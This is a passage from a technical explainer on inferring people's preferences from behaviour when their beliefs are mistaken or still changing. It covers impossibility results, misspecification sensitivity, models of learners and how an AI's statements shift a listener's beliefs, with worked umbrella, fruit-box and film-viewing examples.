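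The product of belief and reward stays the same in every state, so every expected value does too.

In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive a person's probabilities from their choices between bets. His method assumes that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. But an ice-cream seller who earns little on wet days might value money twice as much on those days as on dry ones. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 1/3. A prize of £1 if it rains is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 to her, and a prize of £1 if it stays dry is worth 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. She values the two bets equally, so an observer who applies Savage's assumption concludes that she thinks the chance of rain is 50%.

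Sequences of choices do not remove the problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this point by counting unknowns. With 10 states and 3 actions, for example, a complete record of someone's choice probabilities contains 20 independent numbers, from which an observer would have to work out 30 rewards and 270 independent transition probabilities.

### When nothing is known about a person's rationality

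Mistaken beliefs are only one reason people's actions can fail to match their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without assuming anything about how a person turns preferences into actions. They assume the observer has perfect knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy π, so any difficulty in making the inference cannot come from limited data.

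A planner f is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if f(R) = π. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Every reward function is compatible with the behaviour. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always produces π.
2. The observer therefore cannot rule out serious mistakes. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best one. Whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.
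3. A preference for simple explanations does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running a planner on its reward function yields π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. Several absurd pairs are almost as simple as π.
4. The opposite preference is about as simple as the true one. If f and R are compatible with the behaviour, so are −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward function before applying f. The two minus signs cancel, and they add very little to the program.
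5. The true pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, so an observer who favours simplicity would reject it.

For someone who carries an umbrella on cloudy days, the absurd pairs would be:

| Planner | Reward function | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | The person does not care about getting wet |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for others | The person wants to carry an umbrella for its own sake |
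| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for others | The person hates carrying an umbrella and always does what they hate |

The apple and banana boxes were an example of the fourth step. Someone who prefers apples and knows which box is which acts the same way as someone who prefers bananas and has the boxes mixed up.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first four steps, although the claims about simplicity hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, because somebody could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest program. The fifth step is a conjecture. They support it by pointing out that the true pair must specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.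 Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even one person's judgements change. Even if the conjecture were false, the observer still could not distinguish a preference from its opposite, because of the fourth step.

It may still be possible to infer preferences. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will let an AI infer preferences too.

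The softmax rule is an assumption of this kind. It excludes planners that ignore rewards or seek low ones, but it still allows the idea that people do everything for its own sake. The survey notes that an observer can always reproduce someone's behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. The rule also does not distinguish Ada from Leo.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, compares this situation with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, a physicist can use either. An assistant does not have this freedom, because it uses the inferred preference to choose new actions, and Ada and Leo need different advice.

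### Which errors a model tolerates

A developer who makes some assumptions about people has to consider what happens if those assumptions are false. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for a learner with unlimited data. The person acts according to one behavioural model, g, and the developer assumes another, f. The learner finds a reward function R_H that satisfies

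f(R_H) = g(R*)

where R* is the true reward function. By their stricter standard, f tolerates the error if R_H and R* always rank all policies in the same order. By the weaker one, R_H and R* need only have the same optimal policies.

The softmax model meets the stricter standard only if the error is in the parameter β. It meets the weaker one for any person who has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one in each state. In that case, the exact form of the noise does not affect which policies are optimal. A model that assumes perfect choice is not robust to any error.

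A mistaken belief is more serious than noise because it can make a person usually choose the worse option. Skalse and Abate prove that almost no behavioural model is robust to an error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor, even by the weaker standard.

Both standards require exact agreement. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2023 that nearly correct transition probabilities would lead to a reward function with similar optimal policies, but left the question for later work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found no such guarantee. They used a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies identically and 1 if their rankings are opposite. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor are even slightly wrong, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they describe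 as very large.

An error of one percentage point about a person's beliefs can lead an observer to infer a strong preference that she does not have. For example, a gambler can bet on a coin, winning 1,000 on heads and losing 1,000 on tails. She thinks the coin is fair and has no feelings about gambling itself, so she accepts half the time. An observer who wrongly assumes that she gives heads a 51% chance calculates that she expects to gain 20 from each bet. Since she is indifferent to the bet, the observer concludes that she dislikes gambling enough to offset that gain of 20.

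Small errors in the observed behaviour can also matter. Under the softmax rule, someone who chooses tea 50.1% of the time slightly prefers tea, and someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time slightly prefers coffee. The two behave almost identically, but their preferences are opposite, and the distance between those preferences is 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model, including softmax, has this weakness.

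### When small errors have small effects

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) had reached a more hopeful conclusion, although one of its theorems is as discouraging as these. The theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs from the model as little as one likes and is most likely to take exactly those actions, but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate sets of parameters.

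In Hong and colleagues' example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether the person prefers low or high numbers. The person acts as the developer's model predicts unless θ is below 0.001. Below that threshold, the person's probability density is the model's density multiplied by a billion within a tiny band around the recorded action, then rescaled. If the band is narrow enough, its total probability is still negligible, so the model's predictions are almost exactly right. But the recorded action lies inside the band, so it is overwhelming evidence of a low θ, which the developer's model doesn't account for. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to affect exactly the actions that the developer recorded.

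They then prove that the error stays small under two conditions. One reward function must fit the data best, and both the person's policy and the developer's model must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that the logarithm of each action's probability has a single peak, with a curvature of at least c, as the parameters vary. If somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, making chocolate more valuable to them must never make them switch to vanilla. Under these conditions,

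average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) · D

Here θ̃ contains the inferred reward parameters and θ* the true ones. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's policy and the developer's model, a measure of difference that is 0 when the two are identical.

For mistaken beliefs about how the world works, they also show that

D ≤ 2 · |A| · R_max / (1 − γ)² · Δ

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward and Δ is the largest total difference between the person's transition probabilities and the assumed ones for any action. A better belief model therefore comes with a better guarantee. The guarantee itself can be very weak. With five actions, a maximum reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound on D is 1,000 · Δ. If Δ is only 0.01, D could be as high as 10. The divergence between a 50–50 choice and a predicted 99–1 choice is about 1.6, so a limit of 10 excludes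 very little.

The experiments gave better results than the bound requires. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth more. Their moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time, but they underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too often. The observer had to infer the value of the goal while assuming that the person knew the risk. Small differences between the person's policy and the assumed one led to small errors in the inferred value. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern when the simulated person was too impatient, and in a version of Lunar Lander where the simulated player misjudged the power of the engines or was still learning to play.

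Hong and colleagues also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the imitation policy. As the model came closer to the human policy, the error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell.

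These tests were fairly easy, because each had only one unknown reward parameter. In the test with human data, the researchers could also move their model directly towards the human policy, whereas a developer trying to improve a belief model does not know which way to move it.

### Why the results do not conflict

The results differ mainly in what the developer already knows:

| Source | Knowledge of the person | Possible reward functions | Result |
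|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | None | All | Behaviour rules out no reward function |
| Skalse and Abate | A nearly correct model | All, or a very broad class | The worst error can be large |
| Hong and colleagues | A nearly correct, log-concave model | A family with one best fit | The average error is limited by the model's error |

The gambler example shows how the last two claims can both be true. With stakes of 1,000, the observer's error of one percentage point leads to inferring a dislike of 20 that the gambler doesn't have. With stakes of 1, the inferred dislike is only 0.02. A guarantee for every reward function must hold even when the stakes are enormous, but an average over ordinary tasks may not include any such case.

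The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between reward parameters, so a slight preference for tea is close to a slight preference for coffee. Skalse and Abate use a distance that doesn't depend on the strength of a preference, so these two preferences are as far apart as possible. Skalse and Abate also object that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity holds.

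The encouraging result helps a developer who can justify considering only a narrow family of reward functions. Skalse and Abate agree that this restriction might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the family includes the person's true reward function. Hong and colleagues warn that a developer who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could make a catastrophic error without noticing.

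### Learning people's mistakes from data

A developer could try to learn a person's bias instead of assuming a particular one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), using demonstrations from many similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that learning the bias is difficult without prior knowledge. This fits the argument of Armstrong and Mindermann, who describe two assumptions that can provide such knowledge. The developer can start with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to the person's behaviour, or train the planner on examples with known rewards.

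Hong and colleagues cite work by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which an observer who knew how a person was irrational could infer that person's rewards better than those of a perfectly rational person. Irrational behaviour can therefore be more informative than rational behaviour, but only if the observer knows how to interpret it.

Economists usually assume instead that people's beliefs are accurate, which they call "rational expectations". The survey, published in August 2026, notes that inverse reinforcement learning methods that avoid estimating transition probabilities implicitly assume this too. It finds relatively little work on people with limited rationality, or on whether their poor choices come from mistaken beliefs or from an inability to find the best option.

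### Asking people what they believe

The simplest way to distinguish Ada from Leo is to ask them how likely rain is. An observer who knows that p · L is 1.5 can divide 1.5 by the answer to find L, the loss from getting wet. If Ada says 50%, her loss is 3, and if Leo says 10%, his is 15.

Answers of this kind are least helpful for rare events. If somebody's belief is 2% but they say 1%, the observer infers a loss of 150 instead of 75. It is therefore better to treat an answer q as further evidence than as the exact belief:

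P(R, b | a, q) ∝ P(a | R, b) · P(q | b) · P(R) · P(b)

The new term, P(q | b), is the probability that someone with belief b gives answer q. It can allow for rounding, carelessness or a wish to seem well informed. The developer could estimate it by asking people about things whose probabilities they have just learned.

Paying people for accuracy might encourage careful answers, but it can bring back the problem of state-dependent utility. One common scheme asks for the chance of rain, q, and pays 1 − (1 − q)² if it rains and 1 − q² if it stays dry. Someone who values money equally in both cases earns the most, on average, by stating their true belief. But the ice-cream seller values money more when it rains, so she would do best to say 50% even though she believes the chance is one in three.

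When researchers know what rewards people are pursuing, they can infer people's beliefs without asking them questions, as in the training tasks that Reddy and colleagues used. The survey describes a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson, Rosen and colleagues. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer from the players' serves how the players thought each direction affected their chances of winning. They attribute the players' departures from the best strategy to distorted beliefs.

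### Changing the information or the situation

An observer can also give people new information and see whether they act differently. Suppose that Ada and Leo both accept a forecast of a 30% chance of rain. Ada now takes the umbrella with probability σ(−0.1) = 0.48, and Leo with probability σ(3.5) = 0.97. If a person leaves it at home, that choice is about 18 times as likely under Ada's preference as under Leo's. This assumes that the person believes the forecast and that the forecast changes only their belief.

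Changing the situation helps only if the change affects Ada and Leo differently. If a heavier umbrella raises the loss from carrying it to 2, both take it with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.38. If a better coat halves the loss from getting wet, they still behave alike, since both now expect to lose 0.75.

A bonus that depends on rain does separate Ada and Leo. Suppose anyone carrying an umbrella receives 4 if it rains. This adds 2 to the umbrella's value for Ada but only 0.4 for Leo, so Ada takes it with probability 0.92 and Leo with probability 0.71. As with bets, the observer has to assume that the bonus is worth the same to both on a wet day.

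The survey reports a theorem by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) that an observer can identify a person's rewards up to a constant by seeing the person act in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities. But the observer has to know the probabilities that the person uses in each environment. If the person is mistaken about the probabilities in both, observing more environments will not necessarily correct the inferred rewards.

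Economists also fix the value of one option in advance. In a 2026 study of serialised fiction that the survey describes, Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the value of giving up on a story at 0, which let them work out the value of reading on. According to the survey, if such a fixed value is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

### Reporting a set of preferences

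When none of these procedures is possible, a system can keep every preference that fits the data instead of choosing one. The survey cites economics research showing that some predictions about new situations are the same for every reward function that fits.

In the umbrella example, the system can infer only that p · L = 1.5. Since p cannot be more than 1, L must be at least 1.5. If the true chance of rain is 70%, the expected loss without an umbrella is at least 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. This is more than the loss from carrying one, so the system can recommend the umbrella without distinguishing Ada from Leo.

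If the true chance of rain is 30%, the umbrella is worth carrying only if L is above 3.33, which means the person's own estimate must be below 45%. The candidates now differ on whether the umbrella is worth carrying, so the system has a reason to ask. It only needs to ask whether the person thinks the chance of rain is above or below 45%.

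## Modelling a person who learns while being observed

Ada and Leo were impossible to tell apart because neither changed their estimate of the chance of rain. Someone who is still learning gives an observer more evidence, since each experience may change what they believe and what they do next. In the simplest case, the person learns only from the results of their own actions, and the AI watches silently.

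To model such a person, a developer has to specify three things:

- a starting belief, which is what the person expects before they have any experience
- an update rule, which says how each experience changes the belief
- a choice rule, which applies to the belief the person holds at that moment.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give the person an estimate Q̂(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. All the estimates start at zero. After each attempt at the task, the person updates the estimates for the actions they took:

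Q̂(s, a) ← [N · Q̂(s, a) + y] / (N + 1)

Here y is the value the person just experienced, and N is the number of times they had taken that action in that state before. The person then applies the softmax rule to their current estimates.

A person who learns while being observed can be wrong about how actions work and about what they will enjoy. The model does not distinguish between the two mistakes, because either one makes an estimate too high or too low.

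### Simulating the learning under each candidate preference

The observer sees what the person did and what happened, but not how much the person enjoyed it. The person's current estimates depend on that enjoyment, so the observer cannot calculate them directly. Giles and Chan's algorithm instead runs a separate simulated learner for each candidate reward function:

1. Every simulated learner starts with the same estimates, and every candidate reward function has a prior probability.
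2. The person makes an attempt at the task. For each candidate, the observer calculates how probable the person's actions were, given the current estimates of that candidate's simulated learner.
3. The observer multiplies the probability of each candidate by the result and rescales.
4. For each candidate, the observer fills in the rewards that the person would have received if that candidate were correct.
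5. Each simulated learner updates its estimates using those rewards, and the observer returns to step 2 for the next attempt.

The simulated learners all receive the same events but different rewards, so their estimates diverge. The candidate reward whose learner keeps predicting the person's next move becomes more probable.

### A preference revealed by a change of behaviour

In the paper's simplest case, action A usually produces an apple and action B a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are switched. The person acts twice. For example, suppose the person's preferred fruit is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and β is 2.

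The observer learns nothing about the person's preference from the first choice, because both of the person's estimates are still zero. Suppose the person takes A and gets an apple. If they like apples, their estimate for A rises to 1 and they repeat A with probability 0.88. If they like bananas, the estimate falls to −1 and they repeat A with probability 0.12. An observer who initially considered both preferences equally likely and sees the person repeat A now assigns a probability of 0.88 to the person liking apples.

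The value of ε does not appear in this calculation, but it matters a great deal for somebody who already knows how the actions work. If such a person likes apples, they take A with probability σ(4 · (1 − 2ε)), which is 0.98 when ε is 0 and 0.69 when ε is 0.4. When ε is 0.5, the action has no effect on which fruit appears, so the informed person chooses at random and reveals nothing about their taste. The learner still reveals theirs by reacting to the first fruit.

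At ε = 0.5 the person's reaction is a mistake, since one apple is no evidence that A produces apples. The observer can exploit the mistake only because the observer knows exactly how the person makes it. The signal also fades as the person gains experience, because both running averages approach zero.

The person's starting belief also affects what an observer can infer from their choices. Suppose the disliked fruit is worth 0 instead of −1. Someone who likes bananas and gets an apple still estimates both actions at 0, so they have no reason to switch. Seeing the person repeat A raises the probability that they like apples to only 0.64. If the person had started by expecting 1 from each action, the same choice would raise it to 0.81.

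Learning can reveal differences that practised behaviour hides. Giles and Chan built a small environment with four candidate reward functions that differ only by shaping, a change that cancels out over a whole sequence. Shaping adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, so a practised person behaves identically under all four. A learner compares actions they have tried with actions whose estimates are still zero, so the added amount affects what they do next. Over 500 attempts by a simulated learner with β = 5, the observer became almost certain of the true reward function. Observing the practised person did not change the probabilities of the four candidates.

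### What the wrong assumption costs

A larger test used a 5 × 5 grid with one hole and two squares that gave a reward. Each reward could be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so there were 25 candidate reward functions and the true one had a prior probability of 4%. The simulated person sometimes slipped sideways when trying to move.

An observer who treated this learner as a person with fixed behaviour inferred almost nothing about the reward function. After 181 attempts, the observer assigned the true reward function a probability only slightly above 4%. The inference was about as poor when the observer treated a practised person as a learner. In both cases the early attempts misled the observer most, and the inference improved later, when a learner and a practised person behave more alike.

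The observer did not need to know the exact learning rule, however. Giles and Chan varied a parameter λ that determines how the person judges a move. At λ = 0, the person uses the immediate reward and their estimate of the position they have reached. At λ = 1, they use everything that followed until the end of the attempt. When the true λ was 0.5, every assumed λ between 0 and 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%, which is five times the prior but still far from certain. Only the most mistaken values of λ gave results as bad as assuming fixed behaviour.

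A learner sometimes provides more information than a practised person and sometimes less. On the grid, the learner could provide more when choices were noisy (β = 2), but the practised person provided more at β = 10. In randomly generated environments, each attempt by a learner was less informative than one by a practised person, but 200 attempts together were more informative. Giles and Chan explain that a practised person repeatedly shows only what the best behaviour is, while a learner reacts to many different experiences.

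All these people were simulated, and the observer knew β and the general form of the learning rule. Giles and Chan leave open whether the rule describes human learning well.

### Earlier models of learners

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, point out that when Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, he asked whether an observer could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Most later work assumed that the person being observed had already finished learning.

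In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) returned to people who are still learning what they like, such as someone trying out different ways to arrange a desk. A multi-armed bandit is a choice between several options, or arms, whose average rewards the player does not know. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which one to take, and only the person experiences the reward.

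The main positive result assumes the person is "noisily greedy", meaning they suggest the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot can then try each option occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise take the one the person has suggested most. These trials give the person the experience they need to suggest the right option, and the pair eventually takes the best option almost every time.

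A robot that assumes the person already knows their tastes would skip the trials that help the person learn them, and the pair can then get stuck on a worse option. Suppose a person knows option A is worth 0.5. Option B is worth 0.8 on average but yields 0 the first time they try it. The person goes back to A and keeps suggesting it to the robot, so neither of them tries B again. This error reinforces itself, so it doesn't average out over time as random noise would.

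Chan and colleagues trained robots to help simulated people over 50 rounds with four options, each of which paid 1 or 0. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward, compared with leaving the person alone:

| How the person learns | Correct model | Robot assumes the first rule | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually takes the best option so far, otherwise a random one | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
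| Stays after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Takes each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Gives extra credit to options they are unsure about | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |

The second person does badly alone but is the easiest to help, because each suggestion reveals whether the last option paid off.

These results qualify the tolerance that Giles and Chan found. Giles and Chan varied one parameter within a family of similar learning rules, whereas Chan and colleagues swapped one rule for another. All four people benefited from a robot that assumed the first rule, but a robot that assumed the third reduced the reward of someone using the first by 2.18. Help based on a wrong model of learning can therefore be worse than no help.

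The bandit has no changing state, so it cannot represent a task in which one action affects the next. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to sequences of actions. In its example, Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watches Alice learn a Japanese board game and tries to work out the game's aim from how her play improves.

Their method assumes that the learner's policy keeps improving, and in a particular way:

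π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(Q₁(s, a) / α)

Here π₂ is the new policy, and Q₁ is the value of taking action a and then continuing with the old policy π₁, including a bonus for varied behaviour. The parameter α sets the size of that bonus. An observer who knows both policies, α, the discount factor and the transition probabilities can infer the reward function from the change in policy, up to shaping.

In a small grid world, the observer knew two of the learner's successive policies exactly and recovered a reward function that led to the best possible score, 5.68, although the learner had only reached 0.72. Jacq and colleagues then used recorded behaviour from four simulated robots. They scaled the scores so that 0 was the learner's first observed performance and 1 was its last. An observer trained on the inferred rewards scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of the robots. On the fourth, a hopping robot,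 it scored −0.99, worse than the learner's first attempts. That robot often fell over early in training, and the researchers suspect that the observer mistook lying on the ground for one of the robot's goals.

Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) objected in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* that people do not improve at every step. They assume that the learner adjusts their policy in the direction that would increase the expected return fastest, and look for the reward function whose predicted adjustments come closest to the observed ones. This makes their method less sensitive to occasional setbacks, but it still relies on one account of how people learn.

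### Guarantees without a specific learning rule

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer from much weaker assumptions. A learner acts for T rounds. The observer sees the actions but not the rewards, and in each round produces an estimate Rₜ of the true reward function R*. The paper considers two kinds of learner.

A no-regret learner loses little compared with someone who took the best action a* from the start:

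Σ [R*(a*) − R*(aₜ)] ≤ f(T)

The sum runs over all the rounds, and f(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per round approaches zero. This is the only property of the learner's method that matters.

A converging softmax learner chooses by the softmax rule with a fixed β, using an estimate R̂ₜ that approaches the true reward function. The total error in R̂ₜ over all T rounds is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T.

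The researchers measure the observer's error in three ways, from the least demanding to the most:

- Best-response distance is the reward lost by taking the action that Rₜ ranks highest.
- The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the softmax choice probabilities under Rₜ with those under R*.
- Norm-based distance compares the rewards themselves, for example by taking the largest error for any action.

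The observer succeeds if the average error per round approaches zero:

| Learner | Best action | Choice probabilities | Size of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Converging softmax | Conjectured | Conjectured | Possible |

### Why a no-regret learner reveals only the best action

The observer can estimate the best action by assuming that the learner's last action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. The first estimate is a guess, so it loses at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. After that, the observer repeats each of the learner's mistakes one round later, so the total loss is at most 1 + f(T).

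Suppose thrillers are worth 0.9 to a viewer, comedies 0.6 and westerns 0.3. The viewer watches a comedy, then a western, and then only thrillers, which loses 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. An observer who first guesses westerns and then copies the viewer's previous choice loses 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.5, within the limit of 1.9. If there are several states, the observer needs a first guess in each, and the limit becomes |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states.

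This guarantee is more about imitating the person than understanding them. The inferred reward function gives comedies and westerns the same value, so it can't help choose between them when no thrillers are available. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that knowing only the best action may not be very useful in practice.

No method can do better for every no-regret learner. A viewer who watches only thrillers from the first evening has no regret if thrillers are the only films they enjoy, and also none if they enjoy every genre equally. Their behaviour is identical in both cases, so any estimate that is close to one reward function must be far from the other. The observer's error persists in every round, however long the viewer keeps watching. A no-regret learner has to limit their losses but does not have to try inferior options, and only those trials could show how inferior the options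 are.

A converging softmax learner keeps trying every action because a fixed β gives each one some probability. The observer can therefore count how often the learner takes each action and apply the softmax rule in reverse, as with raters' comparisons, to estimate the differences in value between actions. This method does not model the learning and relies on later choices outweighing early ones. Suppose that β is 2 and that a person picks tea or coffee at random for 20 days, then settles into choosing tea 80% of the time. The true difference in value is 0.69. If the counts equal their expected values, the estimate is 0.31 after 40 days, 0.60 after 200 and 0.68 after 2,000.

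The guarantee applies only after the learner has tried every action, which may take a long time if there are many. It is also weak when some action is very rare, because a small error in a tiny frequency causes a large error in its logarithm. The observer must also know β.

The two conjectures concern this learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect that some method can keep the total error in choice probabilities below a multiple of β · √(|A| · T), where |A| is the number of actions, with a similar limit when there are several states. They prove that a method that succeeds on this measure would also succeed in finding the best action. Part of this already follows from the result on the size of rewards, since an estimate that is close for every action cannot rank a much worse one highest. Proving the conjectures would add a specific rate that covers the early rounds and does not depend on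 how rare the least popular action is.

The softmax learner is itself an idealisation. The researchers note that the softmax rule describes persistent noise rather than exploration, and that this learner is bound to estimate every reward perfectly in the end. Real people often stop learning long before their estimates are perfect, and the estimates of someone with a fading memory may never settle.

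### Recovering the size of preferences from a known strategy

The impossibility result covers every no-regret learner, including one who finds the best option at once. An observer who knows the learner's strategy can do better. Guo and colleagues study learners who use standard bandit algorithms. One of these algorithms tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option when its average reward falls too far below the best average. The required gap shrinks as the number of trials grows, so an observer can estimate how much worse an option is from when the learner drops it. Over 10,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, an option dropped after 300 trials is about 0.50 worse than the best, and one dropped after 1,200 trials is about 0.25 worse.

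Exploration helps the observer only if it responds to the rewards. A learner who tries options at random for a fixed period and then commits to the best one is also a no-regret learner. The length of that period doesn't depend on the rewards, so the observer again learns only which option did best.

Guo and colleagues also prove that the error in an option's estimated reward cannot in general shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the expected number of times the learner tries that option. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many trials. People who quickly abandon an option they dislike avoid further disappointment but reveal less about how much they dislike it.

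Assuming that the strategy is known suits automated experiments, where engineers choose the algorithm, but is much harder to justify for a person choosing films.

### Discarding early data or modelling the learning

The easier approach is to let people practise, discard what they did while practising, and treat the rest as fixed behaviour. Giles and Chan see their grid results as support for this common practice, because early attempts caused the largest errors when the observer ignored learning. In the tea example, discarding the first 20 days removes the bias immediately. This approach works well when people learn quickly, try everything that matters and then provide plenty of data. A developer can check whether learning has finished by comparing reward functions fitted to successive periods. If the functions differ, the person may still be learning.

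But settled behaviour does not always rest on accurate beliefs. A diner who has one bad meal at a restaurant they would normally love may never go back. In the later data they simply avoid the place, which looks like dislike. Only the early visit and the sudden change after it indicate that they are relying on a single bad experience. A developer who discards the record of that visit loses the reason to suggest a second one.

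Modelling how people learn is worth the effort when data are scarce, when people are likely to settle on a choice too early, or when the system has to act before they have finished learning. A film service, for example, has only early data on a new subscriber. To model the learning, the developer needs a record of what the person experienced as well as what they chose, because the simulated learners must receive the same experiences. Given the results of Chan and colleagues, the developer should also test several learning rules and act cautiously where the rules lead to different conclusions.

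A developer who cannot specify how a person learns may still be able to set a limit on how far the person's choices fell short of the best behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes such a limit for each demonstrator and keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. The method is designed for several people of differing skill, but a developer could apply it to one person by treating their early and late behaviour as coming from two demonstrators.

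Suppose the values of thrillers and comedies add up to 1. In the first month, a viewer watches 60% thrillers and 40% comedies, and the developer assumes that the average value of these choices is at most 0.1 below that of always watching the better genre. In a later month, the viewer watches 95% thrillers, and the developer assumes a shortfall of at most 0.02. Under the later assumption, comedies can be better by at most about 0.02, but thrillers can be better by up to 0.40. The first month lowers that upper limit to 0.25, because with any larger difference, watching 40% comedies would have caused a shortfall above 0.1. If thrillers are really better by 0.50, the shortfall in the first month was 0.2, and the developer's limit excludes the true difference.

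## Modelling beliefs that change during a discussion

In the previous section, the AI only watched as learners changed their beliefs through their own experience. An AI that talks with a person can also cause such changes. If it tells a commuter that the train is usually late, the commuter may take the bus tomorrow. The statement is an action that changes the belief behind the person's next choice, so the AI has to consider its effect when interpreting that choice.

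The part of a framework that specifies how beliefs change after a statement, argument or explanation is its listener model. Suppose a person chooses a₁, hears the statement m and then chooses a₂. If b₁ is their belief before the statement and b₂ their belief after it, then

P(a₁, a₂ | R, m) = Σ P(b₁) · P(a₁ | R, b₁) · P(b₂ | b₁, m) · P(a₂ | R, b₂)

The sum runs over every pair of beliefs the person might have held. The term P(b₂ | b₁, m) is the listener model. The AI knows exactly what it said but cannot observe how the person interpreted it.

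### Acceptance, trust and resistance

The simplest listener model is full acceptance, in which the person believes whatever the AI tells them. A more cautious model makes the change proportional to trust:

b₂(s) = τ · b_m(s) + (1 − τ) · b₁(s)

Here b_m is the belief the person would hold if they accepted the statement completely, and τ is their trust in the AI, from 0 to 1. At τ = 1 the person accepts the statement completely, and at τ = 0 they ignore it.

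The value of τ matters a lot for Ada and Leo, who gave rain a 50% and a 10% chance. When both fully accepted a 30% forecast, leaving the umbrella at home was about 18 times as likely under Ada's preference as under Leo's. If they trust the forecast only halfway, Ada's estimate falls to 40% and Leo's rises to 20%. The probability of leaving the umbrella at home is then 0.45 for Ada and 0.12 for Leo, so that choice is only about four times as likely under Ada's preference.

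Someone who reasons by Bayes' rule would instead treat the statement like any other observation. Suppose a person thinks the AI is right 75% of the time about which of two boxes holds an apple. If they gave its claim a probability of 0.5 beforehand, they now give it 0.75. If they gave it 0.1, they now give it only 0.25, and if they were certain it was false, their belief does not change. Under this rule, people with firm convictions change their beliefs less in response to new claims, even when they trust the speaker as much as anyone else.

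People may also resist a claim because it is unwelcome. A developer can represent this by letting τ depend on the claim and on what the person wants. For example, a noodle lover may be slower to accept that the noodle shop has closed than someone who never eats there. Trust then depends on preference, so the AI has to infer them together.

*Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025) describes an AI that models a user's beliefs and updates the model from a record of the arguments they exchange. The model is a probability distribution over everything the user might believe, and all possibilities start out equally likely. Each argument in the record is assigned its own probability of being true in the user's view, instead of one level of trust for the whole conversation, so the model can account for a user who finds some arguments more believable than others.

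### The two boxes after a conversation

In the earlier example, the left box held an apple, the right box held a banana, and the person took the left box. Because there was a 50% chance that they believed the contents were reversed, the AI could learn nothing from this choice about which fruit they preferred. Now the AI truthfully tells them what the boxes hold, and they choose again.

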